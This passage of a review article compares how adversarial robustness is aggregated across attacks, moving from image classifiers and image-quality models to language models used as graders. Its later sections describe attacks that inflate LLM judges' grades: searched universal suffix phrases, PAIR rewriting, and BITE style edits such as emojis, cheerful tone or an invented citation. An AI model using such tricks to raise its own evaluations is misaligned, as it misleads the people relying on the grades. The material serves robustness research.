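Noise doesn't explain all of the difference either. On the same digit model, Carlini's own version of the attack succeeded 66 per cent of the time, almost five standard deviations above the average of the 16 runs. Another attack, which changes only a few pixels, had a success rate of 76 per cent on the platform and 95 per cent with the original software. For PGD, the rate was 82.4 per cent on the platform, while Mądry and colleagues had found 100 per cent. Weak attacks make every defence look better, and they can help some defences more than others.

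On the digit images, an attacker was less likely to succeed with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. A competent search could not have produced this result, because every change within 0.2 is also within 0.6. At 0.5, the attacker can already turn any image solid grey.

### The developers' response and the use of an average

The developers' public response was brief. In the project's README, Ling and colleagues say they reorganised all the code for "better readability and adaptability" and invite contributions and updated versions of the algorithms, but they don't mention the critique or any corrected results. The *DEEPSEC* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists 15 open issues and dates the last change to the code to 21 May 2019, a few days after Carlini posted his critique.

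Carlini advised readers to disregard the tables except as evidence on transfer, meaning how often an image made to fool one model also fools another. Transfer matters because some attackers have no access to the model they want to fool. For this purpose, a mean over attacks can be read as the expected result for someone who picks a published attack at random and reuses its output unchanged.

For such a mean to be useful, the attacks should share a threat model, run on the same inputs and have justifiable weights. Even then, it reflects an attacker who doesn't select the most effective attack. One defence could average 70 per cent with a worst case of 0, while another averages 60 per cent with a worst case of 55. The second would be the better choice for a system under deliberate attack.

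### RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose maintainers include Croce and Hein, avoids most of these problems by running AutoAttack directly on each submitted model. It therefore takes the worst case for each image before averaging over the images.

The leaderboard also ranks models separately for each threat model. A model has one result for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ with a budget of 8/255 and another under ℓ2 with a budget of 0.5, and RobustBench does not average them. ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, has its own ranking, as do accidental corruptions such as blur.

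The rules exclude three groups of models:

- models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere
- models with a random component
- models that solve an optimisation problem each time they make a prediction

All three features can obstruct a standard attack without making the model more robust, so a fixed set of attacks would probably overestimate the robustness of models that have them. The rules make the ranking more reliable, but because of them, a model's absence from the ranking is not evidence of how robust it is.

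*Auto-ART*, an April 2026 preprint by Abhijit Talluri, lists ten entries from a March 2026 snapshot of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking. The highest robust accuracy among them is 71.07 per cent, for a model that classifies 93.27 per cent of unchanged images correctly. So an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 could fool one of the stronger models on more than a fifth of all images. The paper calls the ten entries the "top 10", but they include a small network from 2020 with 43.21 per cent, so they are evidently a selection, and the actual leader in March had 71.07 per cent or higher.

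The ranking is reliable only if its attacks are strong. *Auto-ART* cites a later method, the margin decomposition attack, that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It also treats the belief that withstanding a fixed set of attacks shows safety as the riskiest assumption in the field. A defence's designers know in advance which attacks such a set contains.

### The median smallest perturbation

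The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge allowed the attacks to change during the contest. Some teams submitted image classifiers and others submitted attacks, and the organisers ran them against each other. The attacks could query a model up to 1,000 times per image and received only its predicted label. The classifiers had to be deterministic and could not store information about earlier images.

For the classifiers' score, Brendel and colleagues took the five best attacks and recorded, for each image, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation with which any of them fooled the model. The score was the median of these sizes over the images, and larger was better. Here too the order of the steps matters. Suppose two attacks need the following perturbations on three images:

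| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Attack 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

When tested with either attack alone, the model appears to withstand perturbations of up to 9 on a typical image. The challenge's method gives 1, which is the result an attacker using both attacks would get.

The organisers chose the median to keep outliers from deciding the result. When every attack failed on an image, they entered a conservative upper limit for it, and a few such entries could have dominated a mean. However, the median doesn't show how easily the worst half of the images can be broken. If the smallest successful perturbations on five images are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 12, the median is 4, and it stays at 4 if the second image becomes as easy to break as the first. The median is the perturbation budget at which robust accuracy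 falls to about half, so it describes only one point on the robustness-perturbation curve.

An image that the model already misclassifies needs no perturbation, so low accuracy on clean images lowers the median perturbation size. RoBIC, a 2021 benchmark for image classifiers, uses a related measure, half-distortion, designed to separate robustness from accuracy.

The challenge scored attacks differently from models. A model's score used the minimum perturbation size over attacks, because a defender has to face whichever attack is strongest. For each attack, the organisers pooled its perturbation sizes over all the images and the five best models, and took the median of the pool. They did not take a minimum over models, because they wanted attacks that work in general.

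Choosing the five best models and five best attacks was circular, because the ranking of the models depended on the attacks and vice versa. During the contest, the organisers updated both lists in rounds. For the final ranking, they planned to test every model against every attack on a few images, drop the weaker half of each group, and repeat with more images. Once ten models and ten attacks remained, they would test every pairing on the full test set.

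### Benchmarks of accidental damage

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet test photographs, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. No attacker selects the damage that would lower a particular model's score most, so the intended result is an average over the 15 kinds.

The benchmark averages error rates after adjusting them for difficulty. For each kind of damage c, it adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier:

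CE(c) = (sum of the model's errors on c) / (sum of AlexNet's errors on c)

The mean of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates can change a ranking. Suppose AlexNet has an error rate of 50 per cent on one kind of damage and 90 per cent on another, while model A has rates of 20 and 60 and model B has 30 and 48. B has the lower plain average, 39 per cent against 40, but A has the lower average ratio, 0.53 against 0.57, because A beats B on the kind of damage where AlexNet's error rate is lower.

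The mean corruption error also weights its 15 kinds of damage equally by convention. A camera in a foggy port rarely encounters them equally often, and its owner would learn more from the separate results for fog. Unlike DEEPSEC's average, though, the mean corruption error describes a situation that can occur, in which a user meets many kinds of damage that nobody chose.

### Several types of perturbation at once

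An attacker isn't limited to the distance measure that a model's designers had in mind. MultiRobustBench, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, therefore tests 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per model. These include spatial distortions and colour changes as well as attacks based on the usual distance measures. According to *Auto-ART*, average robustness across the attacks had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing under the worst attack.

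On a task with ten equally common classes, a program that always gives the same answer is right 10 per cent of the time, whatever the attacker does. A model that scores below 10 per cent is less accurate than that program. This is less damning than it sounds, because the worst-case score depends heavily on the largest attack budget the designers chose. A larger budget never helps the defender, so the worst case over 20 strengths comes from the strongest settings, and the 19 weaker levels hardly affect it. If the designers had doubled the largest budget, the worst case would have fallen further, and if they had halved it, some models might have scored above 10 per cent. The average also depends on the largest budget, but less strongly.

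*Auto-ART* treats this finding as contradicting Croce and Hein because, it says, they assume average and worst-case robustness are about the same. But AutoAttack takes the worst case over several search methods within one threat model, whereas MultiRobustBench takes it over several threat models, and a model can do well on the first and badly on the second.

*Auto-ART* also made its own comparison with the ten models from the RobustBench snapshot, and this is where the drops of 12.3 and 23.5 percentage points mentioned earlier come from. The ten have a mean robust accuracy of 63.6 per cent under ℓ∞ on the leaderboard. If the drops start from there, the results are as follows:

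| Measure | Mean over the ten models |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ alone | 63.6% |
| Average over perturbation types | 51.3% |
| Worst perturbation type | 40.1% |

The gap between the average and the worst type is 11.2 points, as the body of the paper states. The abstract wrongly gives it as 23.5.

The "worst" figure is apparently the lowest of a model's accuracies under the separate types, not the share of images that survive all of them. Every model was least accurate under ℓ1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the 40.1 per cent is in effect the mean accuracy under ℓ1. An attacker who could choose the type separately for each image would lower accuracy at least as far, and possibly much further. On average, the ten models classify 89.8 per cent of unchanged images correctly, so if the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks broke entirely different images, the two together would reduce robust accuracy to about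 14 per cent.

The attacks also differed in strength. The leaderboard figures for ℓ∞ come from AutoAttack, but the paper used a single older method for ℓ1 and two for ℓ2. Stronger attacks under ℓ1 and ℓ2 might have produced larger drops. However, large perturbation budgets could have made the reported drops bigger. The paper lists four or five budgets for each distance, from 0.1 to 2.0 for ℓ2 and from 1 to 10 for ℓ1, but doesn't specify which ones produced the drops. A model would lose little accuracy at the low end of these ranges and a great deal at the high end. The 23.5 points are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what such models lose.

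The paper shows separate results under each distance for only four of the ten models, which makes the averages hard to check. It reports a standard deviation of only 1.8 points across the ten drops, so a model at 43 per cent would have lost nearly as much as one at 71. It also gives 23.5 points as both the mean drop for all ten models and the drop for one model, which it uses as an example of testing a single distance giving false comfort. That model started at 70.69 per cent, so it would still have had 47.2 per cent, above the paper's pass mark of 40. There is good evidence, including the rankings in *Adversarial Frontiers*, that models trained for ℓ∞ are weaker under other distances, but the exact size of the drop is not well supported.

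*Auto-ART* argues throughout for worst-case reporting, yet its software also computes a security score from the mean attack success rate:

score = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − mean success rate) + 0.2 × certified share

The certified share is the proportion of inputs with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose two models each have 90 per cent accuracy and a certified share of zero, and each is tested with five attacks. On model P, four attacks always fail and one always succeeds, so the mean success rate is 20 per cent and the score is 0.68. On model Q, all five attacks succeed on the same quarter of the inputs and fail on the rest, so the mean success rate is 25 per cent and the score is 0.66. P gets the better score, although one known attack defeats it on every input.

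## What do the two metrics show for models that grade images and video?

An image-quality model scores how good a photograph looks, and a video-quality model does the same for a clip. These models output a score rather than a label, so if an attacker raises the score without improving the picture, the shift is itself the error. Most perturbations add faint noise, which may make the picture look slightly worse, so the correct shift is zero or slightly negative.

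### Why inflate a rating?

Some quality formulas compare a processed image with the original. The simplest of these are hard to cheat because any changed pixel lowers the score. No-reference models, most of which are neural networks, rate an image without the original. This makes them more widely useful, but they have nothing to compare the image with.

*Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) describes several situations in which people gain from a higher rating. Some video encoders have a setting that optimises output for VMAF, a widely used learned quality model, and this can raise the rating while making the video look worse. Developers who enter a competition can exploit the model that judges it. In a 2021 comparison of video encoders, the leaders by VMAF differed from the leaders by human judgement. Search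 engines are another target, since Microsoft's Bing has used image quality as one feature in ranking image results.

Scores can also be inflated when nobody is trying to cheat. When engineers train an image-restoration network to maximise a learned quality score, the network may learn changes that raise the score without making the images look better to people. Training with LPIPS, a popular scoring model, makes the images brighter, which could cause harm if a doctor has to interpret them.

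### Fifteen models and nine attacks

Antsiferova and colleagues attacked 15 no-reference models, 13 for images and two for video. They tested on about 3,000 images and one high-definition video, and every attack tried to raise the rating. The nine attacks fall into three groups:

- Four follow the gradient separately for each image. They are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a ten-step version called I-FGSM, and two variants of I-FGSM that carry momentum from one step to the next.
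- Three add a universal perturbation, at three strengths.
- Two try to hide the change. One concentrates it in textured areas, and the other holds the mean squared error fixed.

Most of the per-image attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255.

The 15 models use different scales, so the researchers first mapped each model's scores onto the distribution of one of them, MDTVSFA, which agrees best with human viewers. They then rescaled the results:

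s = (score − lowest clean score) / (highest clean score − lowest clean score)

After scaling, every unattacked image has a rating s between 0 and 1. The attacked rating, s′, is scaled with the same two limits, so it can go above 1. A rise of more than 1 lifts even the worst unattacked image above the best one. Because the lowest- and highest-rated unattacked images set the scale, a single image with an unusually low rating could widen the range and make every shift look smaller. The mapping onto MDTVSFA matters less, since the models ranked the same without it.

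### Five ways to summarise the shifts

The benchmark reports five measures. Three of them start from the shift of each image:

absolute gain = mean of (s′ − s)

relative gain = mean of (s′ − s) / (s + 1)

robustness score = mean of log₁₀[max(1 − s′, s) / |s′ − s|]

Absolute gain is the average shift in score. Relative gain gives more weight to images that started with a low score. For example, a rise of 0.30 counts as 0.30 for an image that started at 0 but as 0.15 for one that started at 1.

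The robustness score compares the shift with the room available on the scale. For an image, it is 1 if the room is ten times the shift, 0 if the two are equal, and negative if the shift is larger. A higher robustness score is better for the model, while lower is better for the other four measures.

The other two measures compare the whole set of ratings before the attack with the whole set after it. Let F(y) be the share of clean ratings at or below y, and G(y) the same share for attacked ratings. Then

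Wasserstein score = ± ∫ |F(y) − G(y)| dy

energy distance score = ± √(2 × ∫ [F(y) − G(y)]² dy)

with a plus sign if the mean rating rose and a minus sign if it fell. Suppose all images start at 0.50. If an attack raises every rating by 0.20, the absolute gain and the Wasserstein score are both 0.20, and the energy distance score is 0.63. If it instead raises a quarter of the ratings by 0.80 and leaves the rest alone, the first two measures are still 0.20 but the energy distance score drops to 0.32. Squaring the gap between F and G favours attacks that move many images, so this measure is a poor detector of a few very large shifts.

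Neither of these measures records which image received which rating. If an attack moves one image from 0.2 to 0.8 and another from 0.8 to 0.2, the set of ratings is unchanged, so both measures and the absolute gain are zero even though the order of the two images has reversed. This is a weakness for uses such as image search, where order matters most. *Beyond Score Changes* (2024) presents an attack that targets the order directly. It pushed a standard measure of rank agreement below zero, so the images tended towards the reverse order, and it also changed individual ratings considerably.

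### Why MANIQA and META-IQA trade places

The table gives the pooled results for five of the models:

| Model | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Robustness score | Energy distance | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 0.078 | 0.986 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 0.115 | 1.152 | 0.239 | 0.170 |
| META-IQA | 0.241 | 0.182 | 1.168 | 0.324 | 0.241 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.184 | 0.702 | 0.424 | 0.256 |
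| FPR | 2.591 | 1.730 | −0.229 | 1.409 | 2.591 |

FPR is the least robust of the 15 models by every measure. Its ratings rose on average by more than two and a half times the full range of clean ratings. Which model is most robust depends on the measure. MANIQA has the smallest absolute gain, less than half of META-IQA's, but META-IQA has the better robustness score.

The logarithm is one reason, because it gives heavy weight to images whose scores hardly change. Suppose an attack on model A raises the scores of two images from 0.50 to 0.60, while an attack on model B raises one from 0.50 to 0.501 and the other from 0.50 to 0.90. B has twice the absolute gain, 0.20 against 0.10, but also twice the robustness score, 1.40 against 0.70. If B's smaller shift were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, its robustness score would rise to 1.90, although no user could notice the difference. A shift of zero would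 make the score infinite.

The other reason is that only the absolute gain depends on the sign of the shift. A fall in the rating lowers the absolute gain, which makes the model look better, but it counts against the model in the robustness score, which uses the size of the shift.

Both effects show up in the per-attack results that Antsiferova and colleagues give in their supplement. Their pooled averages fit a simple weighting, in which the universal attacks supply 18 of 24 equal parts (three attacks, three strengths and apparently two training collections) and each of the other six attacks supplies one. Splitting the averages accordingly gives:

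| | META-IQA, absolute gain | MANIQA, absolute gain | META-IQA, robustness score | MANIQA, robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal attacks (three-quarters of the weight) | 0.07 | −0.11 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Other six attacks (one-quarter) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| All | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 0.99 |

META-IQA and MANIQA are almost equally fragile by either measure under the six attacks computed for each image. The disagreement comes entirely from the universal attacks. One of these changed META-IQA's mean rating by at most 0.004, yet by the same weighting it accounts for about half of that model's robustness score. MANIQA's low absolute gain is due in large part to universal patterns that lowered its ratings, by up to 0.32 on average, instead of raising them.

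If an attack lowers an image's rating, the attacker can submit the original instead and lose nothing. If every universal setting that lowered the mean rating counted as zero, MANIQA's absolute gain would be about 0.185, and NIMA's would be the smallest, at about 0.173. NIMA already has the smallest Wasserstein score. That score adds the sizes of rating increases and decreases, which is why MANIQA's is well above its absolute gain, while NIMA's two figures are the same.

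### The average attack and the most effective one

A larger reversal appears when the pooled result is set beside the result for each model's most effective attack. The comparison below uses the energy distance score for eight of the 15 models, with each model's rank among all 15:

| Model | All attacks pooled | Rank | Most effective attack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.207 | 1 | 1.403 | 12 |
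| NIMA | 0.239 | 2 | 1.203 | 5 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.285 | 4 | 1.063 | 3 |
| META-IQA | 0.324 | 5 | 1.307 | 10 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.424 | 6 | 0.836 | 1 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.447 | 7 | 1.011 | 2 |
| PAQ-2-PIQ | 0.675 | 12 | 1.190 | 4 |
| FPR | 1.409 | 15 | 3.344 | 15 |

MANIQA looks twice as steady as CLIP-IQA when the score shift is averaged over all attacks, but much less steady under the strongest attack alone. I-FGSM is the most effective attack on all eight models.

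Antsiferova and colleagues do not make this comparison, which combines two of their tables that aggregate results differently. The pooled figures come from a single calculation over every attacked result, while the per-attack figures are averages across the test sets. The gap between two figures in the same row has no clear meaning, but the order of the models within each column does. The reversal also appears in the absolute gains, where I-FGSM raised MANIQA's ratings by 1.325 on average and CLIP-IQA's by 0.484. The average image attacked on MANIQA thus ended up with a higher rating than the best clean image.

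The reversal holds on both collections of still images but not on the video, where the highest energy distance score was 3.76 for CLIP-IQA and 2.51 for MANIQA. The video is a single scene with very similar frames, so the result is weak evidence about video in general, but it shows that CLIP-IQA is not always the steadier model.

CLIP-IQA's good result may also be partly due to its scale. Five multi-step attacks raised its ratings by 0.470 to 0.484, while the same attacks raised MANIQA's by 0.41 to 1.33. Such a narrow range would be expected if all five attacks pushed CLIP-IQA's ratings close to the top of its scale. If so, the shift is small because the ratings had little room to rise, and an attacker could still get nearly the top rating for almost any picture.

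The average also depends on how the attacks are weighted. Universal attacks make up three-quarters of the published total. If all nine attacks counted equally, MANIQA's absolute gain would rise from 0.10 to about 0.46, and it would fall from first place to fifth, behind RANK-IQA (0.32), CLIP-IQA (0.36), MDTVSFA (0.40) and NIMA (0.43). The published weighting suits an evaluator who worries mostly about fixed patterns, but the per-image attacks better indicate what a competitor who has the test images and the judging model could do.

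### What the confidence intervals leave out

Antsiferova and colleagues give confidence intervals of 0.101 to 0.107 for MANIQA's absolute gain and 0.254 to 0.258 for CLIP-IQA's. They attacked so many images that the averages would hardly change if they repeated the same attacks on new images of the same kind. The intervals measure only this variation between samples of images. The paper's pairwise significance tests between models have the same limit because they use the same gains.

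A rough calculation shows how much the choice of attacks could affect MANIQA's mean shift. Across the nine attacks, the mean shift ranges from −0.22 to 1.33, after averaging the three strengths of each universal attack. If the nine were a random sample of all possible attacks, a 95 per cent interval for the mean would run from about 0.05 to 0.86. This interval is only an illustration, because the attacks aren't a random sample, but it is more than a hundred times as wide as the published one. An interval of this kind doesn't help with the worst case, because one untried attack could produce a larger shift than any of the nine.

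Stronger attacks are probably possible. The researchers ran the iterative attacks for at most ten steps to limit computing time, and they left out I-FGSM with a random start because it was so similar to the standard version. On HYPER-IQA, the single step of FGSM lowered the mean rating by 0.24, while ten smaller steps within the same budget raised it by 1.21. More steps or restarts might well raise it further.

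All nine attacks also use the gradient of the model under attack. *SEGA* (2025) presents a black-box transfer attack on no-reference models. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of No-Reference Image and Video Quality Assessment Models* (Abud, Lavrushkin and Vatolin, 2025), a later paper by three members of the benchmark's wider group, describes another gradient attack. Antsiferova and colleagues acknowledge that a model that withstands their nine attacks may fail against others. They still conclude that MANIQA and four other models are safer to use in practice, but the per-attack results support this only weakly for MANIQA.

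### Do newer benchmarks report the worst case for each image?

The group at Lomonosov Moscow State University keeps the benchmark online (MSU, 2023). The benchmark added 23 models in September 2024 and now covers more than 40, but it still uses nine attacks. Some of the newer models compare an image with its original. The leaderboard averages scores over all attacks, and the methodology defines the same five measures as the paper. None of these measures takes the maximum over attacks for each image.

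*Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, evaluates ways to protect quality models against manipulation. It covers 30 defences and 14 attacks, in both adaptive settings (the attacker takes the defence into account) and non-adaptive ones (the attacker ignores it). The accompanying leaderboard from MSU (2024) ranks defences that clean an image before the model rates it. It uses non-adaptive attacks and averages the results over all images and attacks, so it shares two of the weaknesses that Carlini found in DEEPSEC.

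Language models that can read images are now also used to grade them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) tests six grading methods on 750 computer-generated pictures, using nine existing attacks and a new one, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its main table for image quality gives one score and one change for each attack and method. Chain of Attack, one of the existing attacks, changed the scores by between −0.46 and +1.12 points, from starting values of roughly 63 to 89. Large shifts in opposite directions may have canceled to produce such small net changes, and the largest shift for each picture would show whether they did.

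The existing data may be enough to fill this gap for the original 15 models. Antsiferova and colleagues prepared a file with every score before and after each attack, from which anyone can compute the per-input worst cases. Since I-FGSM was one of the attacks, the mean of those worst cases must be at least the published mean gain for I-FGSM, which is 1.325 for MANIQA and 0.484 for CLIP-IQA. The pooled gains for these two models are 0.104 and 0.256.

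## What do they show for language models that grade text?

Language models now grade exam essays, summaries, research papers and the answers of other language models. As with image ratings, an attacker gains from any undeserved rise in the grade. But a text's grade often has only a few possible values, so a shift is harder to interpret than one in a continuous rating.

### Absolute and comparative grading

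In absolute grading, the model reads one text along with its instructions and returns a grade, for example from 1 to 5. If the evaluator can see the probability the model gives to each grade from 1 to K, they can calculate an expected grade:

expected grade = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

A model that gives a 70 per cent probability to a grade of 4 and 30 per cent to a 5 has an expected grade of 4.3. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 55 and 45 per cent, the expected grade rises to 4.45, but the most likely grade is still 4.

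In comparative grading, the model reads two texts and picks the better one. The order of the texts can affect the choice, so evaluators often run each comparison in both orders and average the results. A text's score is its average probability of winning against the other texts. For 16 texts, this takes 240 passes through the model, compared with 16 if the model grades each text separately.

### Ceilings and unchanged grades

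A text that already has 9 out of 10 can gain only one point, while a text with 4 can gain six. An evaluator who tests an attack only on good texts will therefore measure a small shift, even if the attack gets full marks every time. Dividing by the available room corrects for this:

share of room gained = (grade after − grade before) / (top grade − grade before)

Dividing a text's score shift by the largest rise possible for that text gives 100 per cent whenever the attack takes the score to 10, the top of the scale. This measure treats a rise from 9 to 10 as equal to a rise from 4 to 10, and it is undefined for a text that already scores 10. An evaluator should therefore report it alongside the shift in points.

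The average shift also doesn't show how many grades changed. An average of 0.3 over 100 essays could mean that 10 grades rose by three points or that 30 rose by one, with the rest unchanged. Some grades also rise by chance when the model grades the same text again, so the highest-scoring of many attempts needs regrading before anyone relies on its score.

### Universal phrases

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a universal perturbation made of words, a short phrase that raises the grade of any text when an attacker adds it to the end. They built the phrase one word at a time, trying the words in an English word list and keeping whichever raised the mean score most.

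They ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters, using two sets of texts. One has 100 news passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, and the other has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. A fifth of the passages and conversations served for the search and the rest for testing. The table gives the mean scores before and after adding a four-word phrase, with a separate phrase for each result:

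| Quality graded | Absolute grade | Probability of winning a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.0% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.0% → 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.0% → 54.1% |

On the overall quality of summaries, the phrase closed about 80 per cent of the gap between the summaries' original grades and the top grade of 5. The effect was consistent across the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, with mean rises of 0.95 to 1.13 points in Raina and colleagues' results.

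Grades and winning probabilities have different units, so Raina and colleagues compared the two methods by rank. They attacked one of the 16 summaries at a time and left the others unchanged. The attacked summary's average rank improved from 8.5 to 1.03 under absolute grading, but only to 7.96 under comparative grading. Rank distorts the size of the effect here, because the 16 systems' original mean grades were so close (3.61 to 3.79) that a much smaller rise would also have moved a summary up many places.

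Raina and colleagues suggest that comparative grading is harder to attack because the attack phrase has to work in both positions, making the model pick the first text in one pass and the second in the other. But when they kept the attacked text in one position, the attack worked only slightly better, so most of the difference remains unexplained. A better search might also find stronger phrases against comparative grading.

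The phrases did not transfer reliably to other models. The phrase for the overall quality of summaries had these effects on mean grades:

| Model | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (used for the search) | 3.73 | 4.74 | +1.01 |
| Llama2-7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | +0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | −0.24 |

The mean shift over the four models is 0.35, but none of them has a shift close to that. On GPT-3.5, the score for one system's summaries fell from 3.52 to 2.58, so a student who used this phrase without testing it could lose almost a full point. Transfer worked much better on the conversational replies. According to the paper's abstract, transferred phrases can produce the maximum grade whatever the text, but this is the best case for the attacker.

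### RobustJudge

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of attacks in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, using a framework called RobustJudge that covers 15 attacks, seven defences and eight tasks, including translation, summarisation and writing code. The attacker aims for the top grade under absolute grading, and for a win over an unaltered text under comparative grading.

RobustJudge grades each response with and without the attack. It also measures the quality of both versions with automatic formulas, because an attack that rewrites a response may improve it, which would justify part of the rise in the grade.

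The main results are success rates, not average point gains. Several attacks had high success rates across multiple tasks and models. One of these was PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the input using feedback. Robustness also depended heavily on the wording of the grading instructions, so a success rate describes the combination of a model and its instructions.

Conventional attacks failed against the grader on PAI, Alibaba's commercial AI platform, but combining PAIR with a long suffix changed its verdict. This single result is a best case for the attacker and doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed.

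### Style edits that raise grades

Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, describe BITE, an attack that exploits the tendency of language models to give higher grades to certain styles. The attacker sees only the grades and has 25 rounds per answer. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick one of the three best versions of the answer so far at random.
2. Choose one of eight edits, such as longer wording, a cheerful tone, extra formatting or an emoji. The attack favours edits with a high estimated gain and those it has rarely tried.
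3. Have a second language model apply the edit, then get a grade for the new version.
4. Update the estimated gain for that edit and keep the three best versions.

Yang and colleagues report a success rate above 65 per cent, counting an attack as successful if it raises the grade by any amount. On a 9-point scale, the mean gain ranges from 1.35 points on Llama-3.3-70B to 2.01 on Qwen3-235B. The result for each answer apparently comes from the best version found in 25 rounds, so these gains are averages of per-input worst cases.

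The mean and the success rate together show how much the successful attacks raised grades, which neither shows alone. If an attack raises 65 per cent of grades and lowers none, a mean gain of 1.35 points implies that the grades that rose gained about 2.1 points on average.

The published means probably combine absolute grades with comparisons, which use much shorter scales. In a separate test with Qwen as the grader, scores rose by 2.69 points for absolute grades and 1.42 for comparisons. These average 2.06, close to the 2.01 in the main results. If the main results do mix the two, the rise on the 9-point scale alone is larger than the published mean.

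The number of attempts also affects the comparison with other attacks. BITE had 25 rounds, but the prompt injections it outperformed had only one attempt. PAIR, which had the same limit of 25, came much closer on some graders. On DeepSeek-R1, PAIR gained 1.86 points and BITE gained 1.91. When Yang and colleagues chose among the eight edits at random, the final answers scored only 0.105 points lower on average. Most of the gain therefore comes from the edits and from keeping the best result, not from learning which edit to use.

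The edits are supposed to preserve the answer's meaning, so the correct shift should be near zero. But one of the eight adds an invented book citation, for which a careful grader should lower the grade.

Yang and colleagues also tested five models on grading research papers. The last column of the table assumes a top grade of 9:

| Grader | Before | After BITE | Gain | Share of room gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
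| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 7.44 | 2.16 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 7.63 | 1.96 | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.50 | 0.49 | 16% |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.67 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.90 | 8.38 | 0.48 | 44% |

Only two of the five gains reach a full point. Llama's and Qwen's scores rose by almost the same amount. Llama's score started only 1.1 points below the maximum and rose by nearly half of that, so its small gain is partly a ceiling effect. Qwen's score started almost 3 points below the maximum, so a ceiling doesn't explain its small gain.

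Answers optimised for one grader often failed to raise the grade from another, so replaying them on a second grader has the same weakness as replaying images in DEEPSEC.

### Measures of a grader's consistency

A grader can be unreliable even when nobody attacks it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, tested models that take images as part of their input and choose from a fixed list of answers. In one test, the models graded computer-generated images on a scale from 1 to 5, then on four other scales, such as 6 to 10 or −2 to 2. The five steps had the same meanings on every scale, so a consistent model would always choose the same step for a given image.

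They measured the mean absolute grade shift, which is the average number of steps the grade moved in either direction. Dividing it by 4, the largest possible move, gives the normalised shift. They also calculated the share of images that received the same grade on all five scales.

For JEV-27B-VL, the steadiest model, the normalised shift was 1.81 per cent, or about 0.07 steps. If every change were a single step, each new scale would change about 7 per cent of the grades. The share of images whose grade changed at least once could then be from 7 to 29 per cent, depending on whether the same images changed each time. In the results, 85.75 per cent of images kept the same grade on all five scales, so 14.25 per cent changed at least once. Agreement across all conditions is therefore like a per-input worst case, because a single change is enough for an image to fail.

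LFM2.5-VL-3B kept the same grade on only 31.25 per cent of the images. Its normalised shift was 15.59 per cent, or about 0.62 steps averaged over the new scales. On the scale from −2 to 2 alone, its grades shifted by 1.44 steps, and their rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.706 to 0.123.

Accuracy can hide this kind of inconsistency. In another test, reordering the options changed 24.19 per cent of one model's answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.21 per cent, because the new errors and corrections almost balanced. Like any absolute shift, the grade shift treats rises and falls alike, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker gains. It also doesn't measure whether the grades are right, and a model that gives every image a 3 would have perfect consistency.

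### The Evaluation Robustness Score

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested whether a model changes its decision when someone disputes it. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to compare 100 pairs of answers, then challenged each decision by expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed, or giving reasons to prefer one answer. Repeating the question without a challenge changed 2 of 200 decisions, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

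Their Evaluation Robustness Score (ERS) combines two measures:

- Persuasion susceptibility (PS) is the share of decisions that change after a challenge.
- Directional steering (DS) is the share of decisions that match the answer the challenge supports, minus the same share after a neutral request. A negative result counts as zero.

ERS = 1 − (0.5 × PS + 0.5 × DS)

In the first test, every challenge supported the answer the model had rejected, and the model changed 49 per cent of its decisions. Every change was towards the supported answer, so PS and DS were both 0.49 and the score was 0.51. In the second test, the challenges supported an answer chosen independently of the model's decision. PS fell to 0.194 and DS to zero, so the score rose to 0.903.

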